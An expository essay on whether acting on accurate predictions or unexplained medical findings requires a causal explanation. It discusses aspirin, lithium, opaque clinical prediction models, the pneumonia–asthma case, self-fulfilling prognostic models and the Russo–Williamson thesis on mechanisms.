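# Whether acting on accurate predictions or unexpected findings requires a causal explanation

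## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Some results have good evidence behind them but no explanation. For example, a drug might help patients in trials without anyone knowing how it works, or a program might forecast illness well without anyone knowing what it relies on. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether people may act on such results before someone explains them. The dispute is old in medicine, and it has grown with the spread of learned models, which are programs whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand.

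Aspirin is the usual example. Doctors gave it for pain and fever for decades before the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it works by blocking the formation of prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that almost all the body's cells make. *John R. Vane* (Nobel Prize Outreach, 2025) dates the finding to 1971. In the *Award ceremony speech* for Vane's 1982 Nobel Prize, Bengt Pernow said that Vane had at last explained how the world's most widely used medicine works.

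Lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe to steady mood in bipolar disorder, has never reached that stage. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls the discovery something close to a comedy of errors. Cade had about a dozen cases, and he tried lithium because of ideas about uric acid that turned out to be completely false. Cardiologists recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and a wave of fatal poisonings followed. Mogens Schou, in Denmark, then worked with dogs and found, by trial and error rather than from theory, that lithium was safe if its level in the blood was measured and kept within a certain range.

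Belmaker still sees no proven mechanism. Researchers have described many biochemical effects of lithium but have often failed to replicate them. The most recently described effects do not explain why several epilepsy drugs and antipsychotics also stabilize mood. In *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025) review candidate mechanisms from electrolyte metabolism to mitochondria and also conclude that the full explanation is unknown. The 2026 review *Lithium Therapeutic Functions* reaches the same conclusion.

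Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, consider an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes similar work in neonatal intensive care, where researchers fed monitoring data (heart and brain signals, blood oxygen, temperature and so on) into an analysis system and found patterns that appeared before any symptoms of potentially fatal conditions. Suppose a hospital ward has a learned model of this kind, that its warnings usually come true, and that nobody can tell what in the data it responds to. May the doctors treat a baby because of a warning?

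Doctors have prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they work, and this is sometimes offered as a reason to accept black-box algorithms. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) want more work on the comparison before anyone relies on it, and they start with two differences. Many algorithms change as they take in new data, whereas aspirin acts in the same way year after year. How an algorithm works also depends on people, while how aspirin works is a fact of nature.

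### Four things a person may lack

"Nobody knows why it works" can mean several things, and none of them is the same as not knowing that it works.

Evidence that the result is real comes first. For example, patients who took a drug did better than chance would explain, or a model's warnings proved correct in cases not used to build it. Hardly anyone in the dispute proposes acting without such evidence, though people disagree about how much is enough.

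A causal effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome, whether or not anyone knows how it does so. People can forecast an outcome accurately without knowing whether such an effect exists, as Müller's neonatal patterns show. Some change in a baby's heartbeat may reliably precede an infection, and the staff may still not know whether the change helps cause the illness or is only its earliest sign. In that case, they cannot tell whether correcting the heartbeat would help the baby.

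A mechanism consists of the parts, activities and organisation through which a cause produces its effect. In aspirin's case the parts include the prostaglandins, and the central activity is the blocking of their formation. Lithium shows that one can know the cause and lack the mechanism: trials against placebo have found that it has some effect in some phases of bipolar disorder, and Belmaker, who doubts that it beats its rivals, does not doubt that it is useful. (Some philosophers think the two kinds of knowledge come apart less easily than this. According to the Russo–Williamson thesis, establishing a cause in medicine normally requires establishing both a correlation and the existence of a mechanism.)

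An explanation of the model may also be missing, meaning an account of why a learned model gives a particular output. Durán and Jongsma's example is an algorithm that accurately detects skin cancer in images. Doctors can interpret its results and often verify them, but they cannot say how the algorithm reached them.

An explanation of the model is easy to confuse with an explanation of the phenomenon, which is an account of why the predicted or observed thing happens. A dermatologist may know a good deal about why melanomas arise but not why a program flagged a particular mole. Conversely, someone may read every line of a scoring rule that adds up points for age and blood pressure and still have no idea why patients with high scores fall ill.

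The phrase "causal explanation" can refer to a claim about what caused something or to an account of the mechanism. Biddulph (2025), in *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*, distinguishes knowing how to carry out a strategy from knowing why it works, and uses himself as the example: he has no idea how ibuprofen works, but he knows that taking it relieves pain. That is already causal knowledge, though he doesn't know the mechanism. "She took an ibuprofen" is a causal explanation of why a headache went away, though a minimal one, and a person who finds it insufficient wants to know the mechanism.

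### Opacity

People who worry about learned models usually call the problem opacity. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, revise this. They point out that a process with epistemically relevant elements can be read as an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, so the relevant elements are the steps of a justification. A person can fail to know these steps in two ways. She may have no access to them, because the machine produces and discards them faster than she can follow. Or she may have access to every step but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in a finite time. In their final wording, a process is opaque to someone who "doesn't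 have access to and can't survey all of the steps of the justification".

That definition is better read as saying that a process is opaque if its user cannot access its relevant steps or cannot survey them. The definition joins the two conditions with "and", but in the reasoning that leads up to it, either failure is enough. Taken strictly, the "and" would mean that a learned model stops being opaque as soon as its owner can print out all of its internal numbers, even if she still cannot survey the steps.

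Opacity is also always opacity to somebody. A program that prints a greeting on the screen is not opaque, Durán and Formanek note, to a person who wrote it in machine code and knows the circuits of the processor. An MRI scanner is opaque to many of the doctors who rely on it and much less so to the engineers who built it. Müller sorts the cases by who is in the dark:

- Under shallow opacity, the people whom a decision affects do not know how the system reached it, although the institution that runs the system could find out. A bank tells a customer that "the system has decided" and leaves it there.
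- Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either. This is the ordinary "black box" of machine learning.
- Under deep opacity, the experts could not find out even with their best efforts.

Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements of the process. Durán and Formanek take "impossible" in the everyday sense of beyond what a human being can do with limited time, space and mental capacity. By that measure, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, so full inspection is a poor general condition for trust.

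Aspirin before 1971 was not opaque in this sense. The argument for giving it rested on patients who got better, and a sceptic could go through it case by case. Nobody could follow what the drug did in the patient's body, but that process was not a step in the argument. In the neonatal ward, the learned model's hidden process produces the claim that this baby is at risk, so it looks like a step in the doctor's reasoning that she cannot check. She can reply that her reasoning rests on the model's record, just as the case for aspirin rested on the patients, and includes no step inside the model. This reply relies on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say why the process is reliable.

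### Explaining, justifying and acting

Müller traces the worry about opacity to the human practice of giving reasons. When a bank turns down an application for a credit card and the applicant asks why, she wants a justification as well as the cause of the refusal. "The model gave weight to your postcode" may be a true explanation of the refusal without justifying it. Conversely, a doctor can justify heeding the sepsis model, because its warnings have usually been right and the treatment is cheap and fairly safe, without any explanation of how today's warning came about. Müller adds that the aim is for the people who use the machine to be able to account for the decisions they base on it, and that nobody yet expects the machine to account for itself.

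A second gap lies between being justified in believing something and being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma return to the premature baby. The algorithm has found a raised risk of sepsis, and all the doctors accept the finding. Some give antibiotics at once, on the principle of safety first. Others wait for symptoms on the same principle, because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies would never have fallen ill. The same data support both courses. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a justified belief in the result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Véliz and colleagues agree and give a starker example. A clinician may be justified in believing an algorithm's diagnosis of cancer but not in giving chemotherapy.

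A doctor may be right to give a baby antibiotics at a one-in-ten risk of infection, even though she does not believe the baby is infected. She has to justify only her belief about the size of the risk.

Véliz and colleagues also doubt that facts and values can be cleanly separated in practice. An algorithm that seems only to diagnose may contain a judgement about what counts as a healthy body. One that recommends a course of chemotherapy may include a trade-off between pain and length of life, and if it is opaque, the patient and the clinician have little means of finding out. A missing explanation of the model then matters even if every forecast is accurate, because the patient needs to check whether she shares the priorities behind the advice.

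### Aristotle's practitioner and theorist

The dispute has an ancient form. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, compares two people who want to produce health. One knows that light meats are easy to digest and wholesome, but does not know which meats are light. The other knows that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle backs the person who knows about chicken, because action deals with particular cases. It is best to have both kinds of knowledge, he says, but if one can have only one of them it should be the knowledge of particulars. (The translations differ on how ignorant the practitioner is. In another English version of *The Nicomachean Ethics* he knows that chicken is "light and wholesome", which hands him a good part of the reason.)

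Aristotle argues in *Metaphysics* that doctors with experience but no theory often succeed where those with only theory fail, because a doctor treats a particular person, such as Callias or Socrates, and not man in general. He still ranks those who know the cause as wiser, even if they cure no more patients, because they understand why the thing is so and can teach it.

*The Nicomachean Ethics* also warns against demanding the cause in all matters alike, and says that in some cases it is enough to show the fact correctly. Its example is the starting-points of an inquiry, which one cannot derive from anything earlier because explanation begins with them. Lithium's effect presumably does have a cause, though nobody has found it, so the warning supports the use of unexplained drugs less than the passage about chicken does. The comparison in that passage also leaves out the possibility that the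 explanation is wrong. Aristotle's theorist has a true theory that he cannot apply, whereas Cade had a false one that led him to a useful drug.

### Three forms of the demand

People who say that explanation should come before action may mean a weak, a middle or a strong demand.

In the weak form, people may act on a well-tested result without an explanation, but an explanation is worth seeking and its absence is a reason to keep watching. This view clearly has some merit. Pernow said that Vane's finding about aspirin also gave researchers an important tool for studying what prostaglandins do. Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what accumulates while the explanation is still missing.

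In the middle form, the need for explanation is a matter of degree. Müller says the degree depends on the stakes, with people expecting very full justification in courts and safety-critical work and much less elsewhere. Biddulph ties it to how widely a strategy has to work. A chess novice can win some games with a memorised opening, but he needs to know why it is good when his opponent does something unforeseen. Micah Carroll, in a reply to Biddulph, doubts that more causal understanding always helps, since detailed causal models are often too unwieldy to use. Müller's and Biddulph's criteria can conflict, because a grave decision may still fall within the cases that somebody has tested. Stakes are also an uncertain guide because higher stakes can make waiting more dangerous, as they do for a baby who may have sepsis.

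Under the strong form of the requirement, nobody may act on a result until someone has explained it, at least where lives or liberty are at risk. Durán and Jongsma attribute a view of this kind to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who would exclude black-box algorithms from sensitive fields such as medicine.

Anyone who holds one of the three positions must also specify what kind of knowledge is missing. Rudin's objection concerns the explanation of the model, so it does not apply to lithium, which involves no model. Someone else might hold the strong form about causes, refusing ever to treat a patient based on a correlation alone, but hold only the weak form about mechanisms. A strong demand for mechanisms would have kept aspirin from patients until 1971 and would rule out lithium now.

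## When a decision needs causal knowledge and when a prediction is enough

Before 1971, doctors knew that aspirin eased pain but not how. Some decisions require even less causal knowledge. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker deciding whether to invest in a rain dance during a drought with a commuter who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The policymaker needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, but the commuter only needs to know how likely it is to rain.

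### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg and colleagues derive the distinction from a payoff function, π(X₀, Y). Y is the outcome, here the amount of rain. X₀ is whatever the decision-maker controls, such as the umbrella or the dance. They assume that she knows π, which gives how well off she is for each combination of X₀ and Y. She does not know Y, which depends in some unknown way on X₀ and on other things, such as the season and the clouds.

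To choose X₀, she asks how her payoff changes when she changes X₀ a little. Her choice can affect the payoff directly, with the weather held fixed, or it can affect the payoff by changing the weather. The chain rule of calculus adds the two routes together:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the change in her payoff from a little more umbrella, with the weather held fixed. An umbrella is very useful in a downpour and useless on a dry day, so she needs a prediction of Y to estimate this term. The factor ∂π/∂Y is how much rain affects her payoff. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the causal effect of her choice on the rain, which no forecast provides.

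Most decisions involve both routes. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is a pure prediction problem because carrying one does not affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the second term of the sum disappears. Deciding whether to do a rain dance is a pure causal problem because dancing could help the policymaker only by bringing rain, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero.

Suppose getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella. The commuter should then take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in ten. Suppose also that the policymaker values rain 20 times as much as he minds holding the dance. The dance is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of rain by more than five percentage points. He can't learn whether it does from a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, however accurate. Past records could even mislead him, because if people tend to dance when clouds gather, rain will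 follow most dances even if dancing has no effect.

The commuter's decision depends only on the predicted value of Y, so her forecaster can use any feature that improves the forecast, such as a falling barometer, even though barometers do not cause rain. Machine-learning methods also accept errors in the weights of individual features in return for better predictions overall. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a formula with two weights, estimated at 1 ± 0.001 and 4 ± 10. Four is the best unbiased estimate of the second weight, but shrinking it towards zero gives better forecasts. The weights in a good forecasting model are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if somebody changed the features.

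The commuter does rely on some causal knowledge. She knows that umbrellas keep people dry, which is part of the payoff function, and that carrying one does not cause rain. She can act on the forecast without knowing why it rains or how the forecaster's model works, because she already has the causal knowledge the decision requires.

### Who is at risk and who would benefit

The paper's real example is hip and knee replacement for osteoarthritis, which about 500,000 people a year receive through Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly. An operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards has gone through the pain for nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues took 98,090 patients who had a joint replaced in 2010. They fitted a model to 65,395 of them, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the other 32,695.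 Overall, 4.2% of the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest, 43.5% died. (The running text of the paper gives 56%, but the 43.5% in its table fits the paper's other claim, that this group accounted for a tenth of all futile operations.)

They then simulated reallocating operations from the riskiest 10% of recipients to eligible patients of medium risk who had not had surgery. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would live to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, or between three and four people for every futile operation averted.

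This counts as an umbrella problem only because the researchers took steps to remove the causal term. Surgery itself can kill, so they left out deaths in the first month. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might gain the most from a new joint. Visits to doctors for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which suggests that the riskiest patients do not gain the most. This check is sensible but indirect, because it measures joint trouble before surgery, not the relief surgery brought.

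Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, repeats a warning from her 2017 *Science* article that the people most at risk may not be those whom an intervention helps most. She accepts that someone who will almost certainly die soon should not have a hip replaced. Deciding which of the others should have the operation is a causal question, and answering it may take an experiment. Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, reports a commercial example from the *Science* article. Firms often direct discounts and emails at the customers who seem most likely to leave. One firm that analysed this more rigorously found only a 50% overlap between those customers and the ones on whom such efforts worked best.

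Athey also explains why ordinary testing does not expose this kind of mistake. Hotels raise their prices as they fill up, so a chain estimating its rivals' occupancy is right to treat high prices as a sign of full hotels. But a manager who concluded that raising prices would fill his rooms would lose money. A model that included the true causal effect of price would fit new data from the same market worse than one that relied on the correlation, because high prices go with full hotels in those data too. The wrong model for the manager's decision would therefore score higher on the usual test, which measures accuracy on cases not used to build the model.

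Bail decisions have the same difficulty. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether he will commit a crime if released, but if the judge jails him, no one can observe what he would have done. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could reduce both crime and the share of minority defendants in jail. They add that such gains depend on unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions.

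### Pneumonia and asthma

A well-known example of a good forecast that would have led to a bad decision comes from a large project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, with 46 features for each patient, including age, heart rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and any history of asthma. The researchers fitted their models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

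The researchers scored the models by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the 1990s, neural networks scored highest. On one dataset they reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, their lead was about 0.02.

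The team still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. Another program in the comparison produced rules that people could read, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, though doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in his talk slides that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner.

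The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, though they could not look inside them to check. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they worried more about similar faults they had not thought of. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

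Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these last two groups too receive earlier or more aggressive care.

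A small table with invented figures shows how a correct prediction can kill people.

| Patients | Care they get now | Deaths under current care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | Intensive care | 50 | 250 |
| 1,000 without asthma | Ordinary ward | 110 | 130 |

A model fitted to this hospital's records puts the risk of death at 5% for asthmatics and 11% for the others. Both figures are right and will stay right for new patients who get the same care. If the hospital needs beds and sends home the asthmatics because their risk is lower, deaths among them rise from 50 to 250, and total deaths rise from 160 to 360. If it sends home the patients without asthma instead, the total is 180. The decision depends on how many lives hospital care saves in each group, which is 200 for the asthmatics and 20 for the others. The records contain only the deaths under current care,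 so nobody can work out either number from them.

### London's reply

The philosopher Alex John London, who argues that medicine often has to act without explanations, denies that the asthma rule shows a bias in the model. He thinks the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care. The problem is not limited to asthmatics, because every patient's outcome reflects the care they received. London would use each model only for the decisions it has been tested for. He thinks hospitals could legitimately use the pneumonia model to identify kinds of patients who do badly under standard care and might need more.

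London adds that if the data had included each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is very dangerous without intensive care. This seems too optimistic. If every asthmatic went to intensive care, the data would contain no asthmatics treated without it, however detailed the records were. If a few did not go, they were probably the mildest cases, so their outcomes would make going without intensive care look safer than it is.

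The main reply is sound, and it removes one demand for explanation. A hospital manager can ask what treatment the patients in the data received, and whether the new decision would change that treatment, without knowing how a model works and even before anyone has fitted one. To see why the answer matters, she has to know that hospital care affects who dies, but she doesn't need to know how intensive care saves asthmatics. So the reply requires knowing about a causal effect, but not its mechanism. Someone who didn't know about the effect would see nothing wrong with using the risk of death under hospital care to decide who can do without it.

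The 1990s case is less favourable to London. The researchers knew that hospitals treat their patients, but they noticed the problem only when they saw a readable rule about asthma. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they still didn't know about similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, because the rule-based program had learned no rules about them.

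London's restriction would also have protected those patients, because it rules out using the model for admissions until somebody has tested that use. But the project was building models precisely to guide admissions. A test that could lift the restriction would have to measure how using the model for admissions affects patients, which is a causal question.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

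In the invented hospital, the harm would at least be visible afterwards, because a quarter of the asthmatics would die instead of the predicted 5% and the model's AUC would fall from 0.60 to 0.38. But van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a harmful model can also look better once doctors start using it.

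One example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest expected survival. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a poor prognosis and the centre stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would help and gives it to patients who gain nothing from it.

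The example has no figures, so suppose that there are equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. Six-month survival is 60% for slow-growing tumours with or without radiotherapy, and for fast-growing tumours it is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. While the centre treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, so the gap in survival between the groups doubles and the AUC rises to 0.71. Anyone who monitored the model by its AUC would report an improvement, even though one in five patients with fast-growing tumours had died within six months for lack of treatment.

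Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Their proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and a cut-off for deciding who gets treatment. In that setting, whether the new policy does harm does not depend on how accurate the model was beforehand. Good results in external validation, where a model is tested on data from places or times not used to build it, therefore don't guarantee that using it will help patients. Their simulations also produced harmful self-fulfilling prophecies without extreme treatment effects.

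A model can also look inaccurate because acting on its warnings works. Suppose a neonatal ward gives antibiotics to every baby its sepsis model flags, and the antibiotics prevent many of the infections. Most of the flagged babies then stay well, so the warnings look like false alarms. A manager who watched only the model's accuracy might withdraw it, although it was saving lives.

Another common check is calibration, which asks whether about 40% of the patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival do survive. It would raise an alarm in the radiotherapy example, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove an awkward result about calibration too. For each group of patients,

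change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment

In the example, the centre withdraws a treatment that raises the survival rate by 20 percentage points, so the rate falls by that amount. A model that was well calibrated before its introduction stays well calibrated only if the outcome rate stays the same in every group. This requires that, in each group, the treatment either did not change or had no effect on the outcome. A model that remains perfectly calibrated has therefore not changed patients' outcomes.

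Many experts recommend updating a model when its performance drifts. In the radiotherapy example, this would make things worse. A model refitted to recent data would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. That prediction would now be correct, but it would give the centre a stronger reason not to treat them.

Doctors use forecasts in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which are intended partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Doctors cannot tell from the scores' accuracy how many of those patients the treatment would have helped. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. The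 model puts people who have had stem-cell transplants in that group. Their survival may then worsen because they no longer get ECMO, and nobody would find out if the technology later improved enough to save them.

People may also respond to a model directly. Athey points out that if aid goes to homes that look poor in satellite images, residents may change how their homes look from above. Lydia Liu, Deb Raji, Angela Zhou and their co-authors conclude more generally in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) that putting a prediction system into use is in effect a policy intervention, because it changes how decision-makers act. In terms of the payoff function, the designers of such a system treat ∂Y/∂X₀ as zero when it is not.

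### Testing the decision itself

A hospital can resolve this difficulty without knowing the mechanism, by testing experimentally whether patients do better when their doctors use the model. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model and then compare average patient outcomes between the two groups. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is less reliable, because other policies may have changed in the meantime.

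Such a trial treats everything between the model and the patient as a single intervention, including how the model makes its forecasts, whether doctors use them, which treatments they give or withhold, and how those treatments act on the body. If X₀ in the payoff function now stands for use of the model, the trial estimates the whole of dπ/dX₀ without separating the two routes. A large enough trial at the radiotherapy centre would show that patients died sooner when their doctors had the model. The researchers would not need to know how tumours respond to radiation, and the rise in the AUC would not mislead them.

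A trial's result applies to the decision that the researchers tested. If a hospital changes the cut-off for acting on a prediction, or starts from a different standard of care, the intervention is different and its effect may differ too. An average effect can also hide harm to a small group. Some trials are impractical. Athey's example is the minimum wage, which no government would raise and lower at random across many places to see what happened.

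The researchers on the pneumonia project had aimed to run a clinical trial, and the neural networks were strong candidates for it. A trial might well have revealed the problem with asthma, but it would have done so through the deaths of asthmatics kept out of hospital because of the model's predictions. The researchers rejected the networks before any trial because another program had produced a rule they could read, and they knew enough medicine to distrust it.

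## Whether a causal claim needs a known mechanism

In replying about the pneumonia model, London assumes that someone can establish a cause without knowing its mechanism. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a thesis that seems to rule this out.

Williamson (2019) argues in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally have to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are appropriately correlated and that some mechanism leads from the cause to the effect and can account for the correlation. "Appropriately correlated" means that the two remain correlated after researchers allow for every plausible confounder, a factor linked to both, such as a common cause. A claim counts as established when researchers may use it as evidence in later work, which requires them to be highly confident that it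 is true and that new findings will not unsettle it. The word "normally" allows for exceptions. For example, failing to treat a patient can cause a blood clot, but no mechanism can start from a treatment that never happened.

The thesis requires researchers to establish that a mechanism exists, but not to know its details. A doctor in 1960 who had never heard of prostaglandins could have met this requirement for aspirin if she had good enough grounds to think that some mechanism led from the tablet to the relief.

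### Two arguments for the thesis

One argument starts from the limits of statistics:

1. A correlation in the data can have many explanations, and causation is only one of them.
2. Some of the others remain possible even if the correlation is real and not an accident of the sample. An unsuspected common cause is an example.
3. Establishing a correlation is therefore not enough to establish a cause.
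4. If A does cause B, some mechanism leads from A to B and accounts for the correlation.
5. To establish that A causes B, one must therefore also establish that such a mechanism exists.

Williamson lists a dozen rival explanations of a correlation. The table describes seven of them and adds the usual way of dealing with each in a trial.

| Rival explanation | What happens | Usual precaution in a trial |
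|---|---|---|
| Reverse causation | The illness leads to the treatment | Assign the treatment before the outcome occurs |
| Confounding | Another factor lies behind both | Assign many patients at random |
| Performance bias | Treated patients also get different care | Keep staff from knowing who has the treatment |
| Detection bias | Researchers measure the two groups differently | Keep assessors from knowing who has the treatment |
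| Chance | The sample is too small | Enlarge the trial and repeat it |
| Fishing | Researchers measure so many outcomes that one is likely to differ | Name the main outcome in advance |
| Time trends | Two things rise together for separate reasons, as coeliac disease and HIV have done | Compare groups over the same period |

None of these precautions requires knowing the mechanism, though that knowledge can help, for instance by suggesting which confounders to look for. The first three steps show only that researchers need more than a correlation, and a well-run trial can often supply it. The philosopher Michael Wilde makes a similar criticism of this part of the argument.

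The other argument starts from the fact that doctors use causal claims to predict what a treatment will do, which requires that the cause make a difference to the effect. Doctors also use causal claims to explain why people fall ill, and Russo and Williamson think that explaining an illness means pointing to a mechanism that produced it. If so, a causal claim implies both a correlation and a mechanism. Establishing a claim requires establishing what it implies, so a researcher must establish both to establish a cause.

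Broadbent (2011) accepts part of this in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*. He interprets "smoking causes lung cancer" as a claim that some mechanism links the two. But he thinks people can know that a mechanism exists before they know what it is, just as he knows something is holding up his floor without knowing what. People in Turkey knew for centuries that adding water turns raki cloudy, and it would be absurd to say they didn't know this until somebody worked out the chemistry.

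Broadbent also argues that a general demand to identify mechanisms would leave nobody with any causal knowledge. A mechanism is a series of causes and effects, so each step would need a mechanism of its own. The search would either end at steps for which nobody can find a further mechanism or never end. This is a good argument against requiring an identified mechanism for every causal claim, but it has less force against Russo and Williamson, who require only that a mechanism exist and limit their thesis to medicine.

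Williamson illustrates the thesis with mobile phones and cancer. In 2013, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which judges whether substances and exposures cause cancer, published a review of the evidence. The largest study had found a correlation between the longest call times and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study had confirmed it. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, and IARC thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation for the correlation. It left open the possibility that phones cause cancer but did not consider it established.

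The example supports the thesis less well than it seems to. If chance produced the figures, phone use and cancer were not correlated in the population, so the agency had not established the correlation either. The lack of a mechanism gave the agency a reason to distrust the studies, but that doesn't show it would have needed a mechanism if the correlation had survived every check.

### Childbed fever and smoking

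In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, compared two maternity wards in his hospital. Childbed fever, an infection that often killed women after they gave birth, was more common in the ward where medical students worked. He concluded that the students were carrying something on their hands that caused the fever. After they began disinfecting their hands, the difference in deaths between the wards shrank. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, mainly because they saw no plausible mechanism. Germ theory provided one decades later.

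Russo and Williamson cite this history in support of their thesis, since doctors accepted the cause only once they had a mechanism. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, thinks it shows that the thesis is dangerous, because hospitals could have saved many mothers and babies by adopting disinfection when Semmelweis reported his results.

Broadbent asks whether the thesis describes how doctors behave or prescribes how they should. It may describe their behavior accurately, but they may be wrong to behave that way. If it is a rule, it has the startling consequence that, had germ theory never been developed, people today would be right to dismiss Semmelweis, however much evidence for disinfecting hands they had gathered since.

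Williamson can avoid that consequence because he thinks enough good studies can establish that some mechanism exists. But on this view, Semmelweis could have made his case with more studies, without germ theory.

The doctors who rejected Semmelweis thought they already knew the mechanism. They believed that bad air, or miasma, spread disease, and his claim that dirty hands spread it did not fit. John Snow met the same resistance when he traced cholera to the water supply. Semmelweis's own theory, that decaying animal matter spoiled the blood, was also wrong. Broadbent concludes that finding the mechanism is "a good goal, but a lousy method". People who demand a mechanism tend to accept the ones they already believe in, and may reject good evidence that conflicts with them.

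Smoking is a harder case for defenders of the thesis, because doctors accepted that it causes lung cancer before anyone had confirmed how smoke produces tumours. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians in London reviewed the studies that linked cigarettes to the disease. It considered whether a common cause might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, and decided that smoking itself was the best explanation. It suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places.

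The philosopher Donald Gillies responds by weakening the thesis. He thinks researchers must establish the correlation, but the mechanism need only be plausible, meaning that general background knowledge supports it even if nobody has tested it directly. Smoking met this standard by 1976, when Richard Doll and Richard Peto reported on twenty years of deaths among British doctors. Scientists knew by then that smoke contains many chemicals, that some of them probably reach the lungs and that some chemicals cause cancer.

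This weaker demand fits the case of smoking well, but it might not have helped Semmelweis. The background knowledge of his time favoured bad air as the cause of disease, so a careful doctor who asked for a plausible mechanism might still have rejected his claim.

Wilde thinks that defenders of the thesis face a dilemma. If they don't weaken it, they have to deny that epidemiologists had established that smoking causes lung cancer, and that denial is hard to believe. If they adopt Gillies's version, they can no longer use the argument from explanation. That argument assumes that a causal claim implies the existence of a mechanism, and that establishing a claim requires establishing what it implies. Anyone who requires only a plausible mechanism must give up one of these assumptions.

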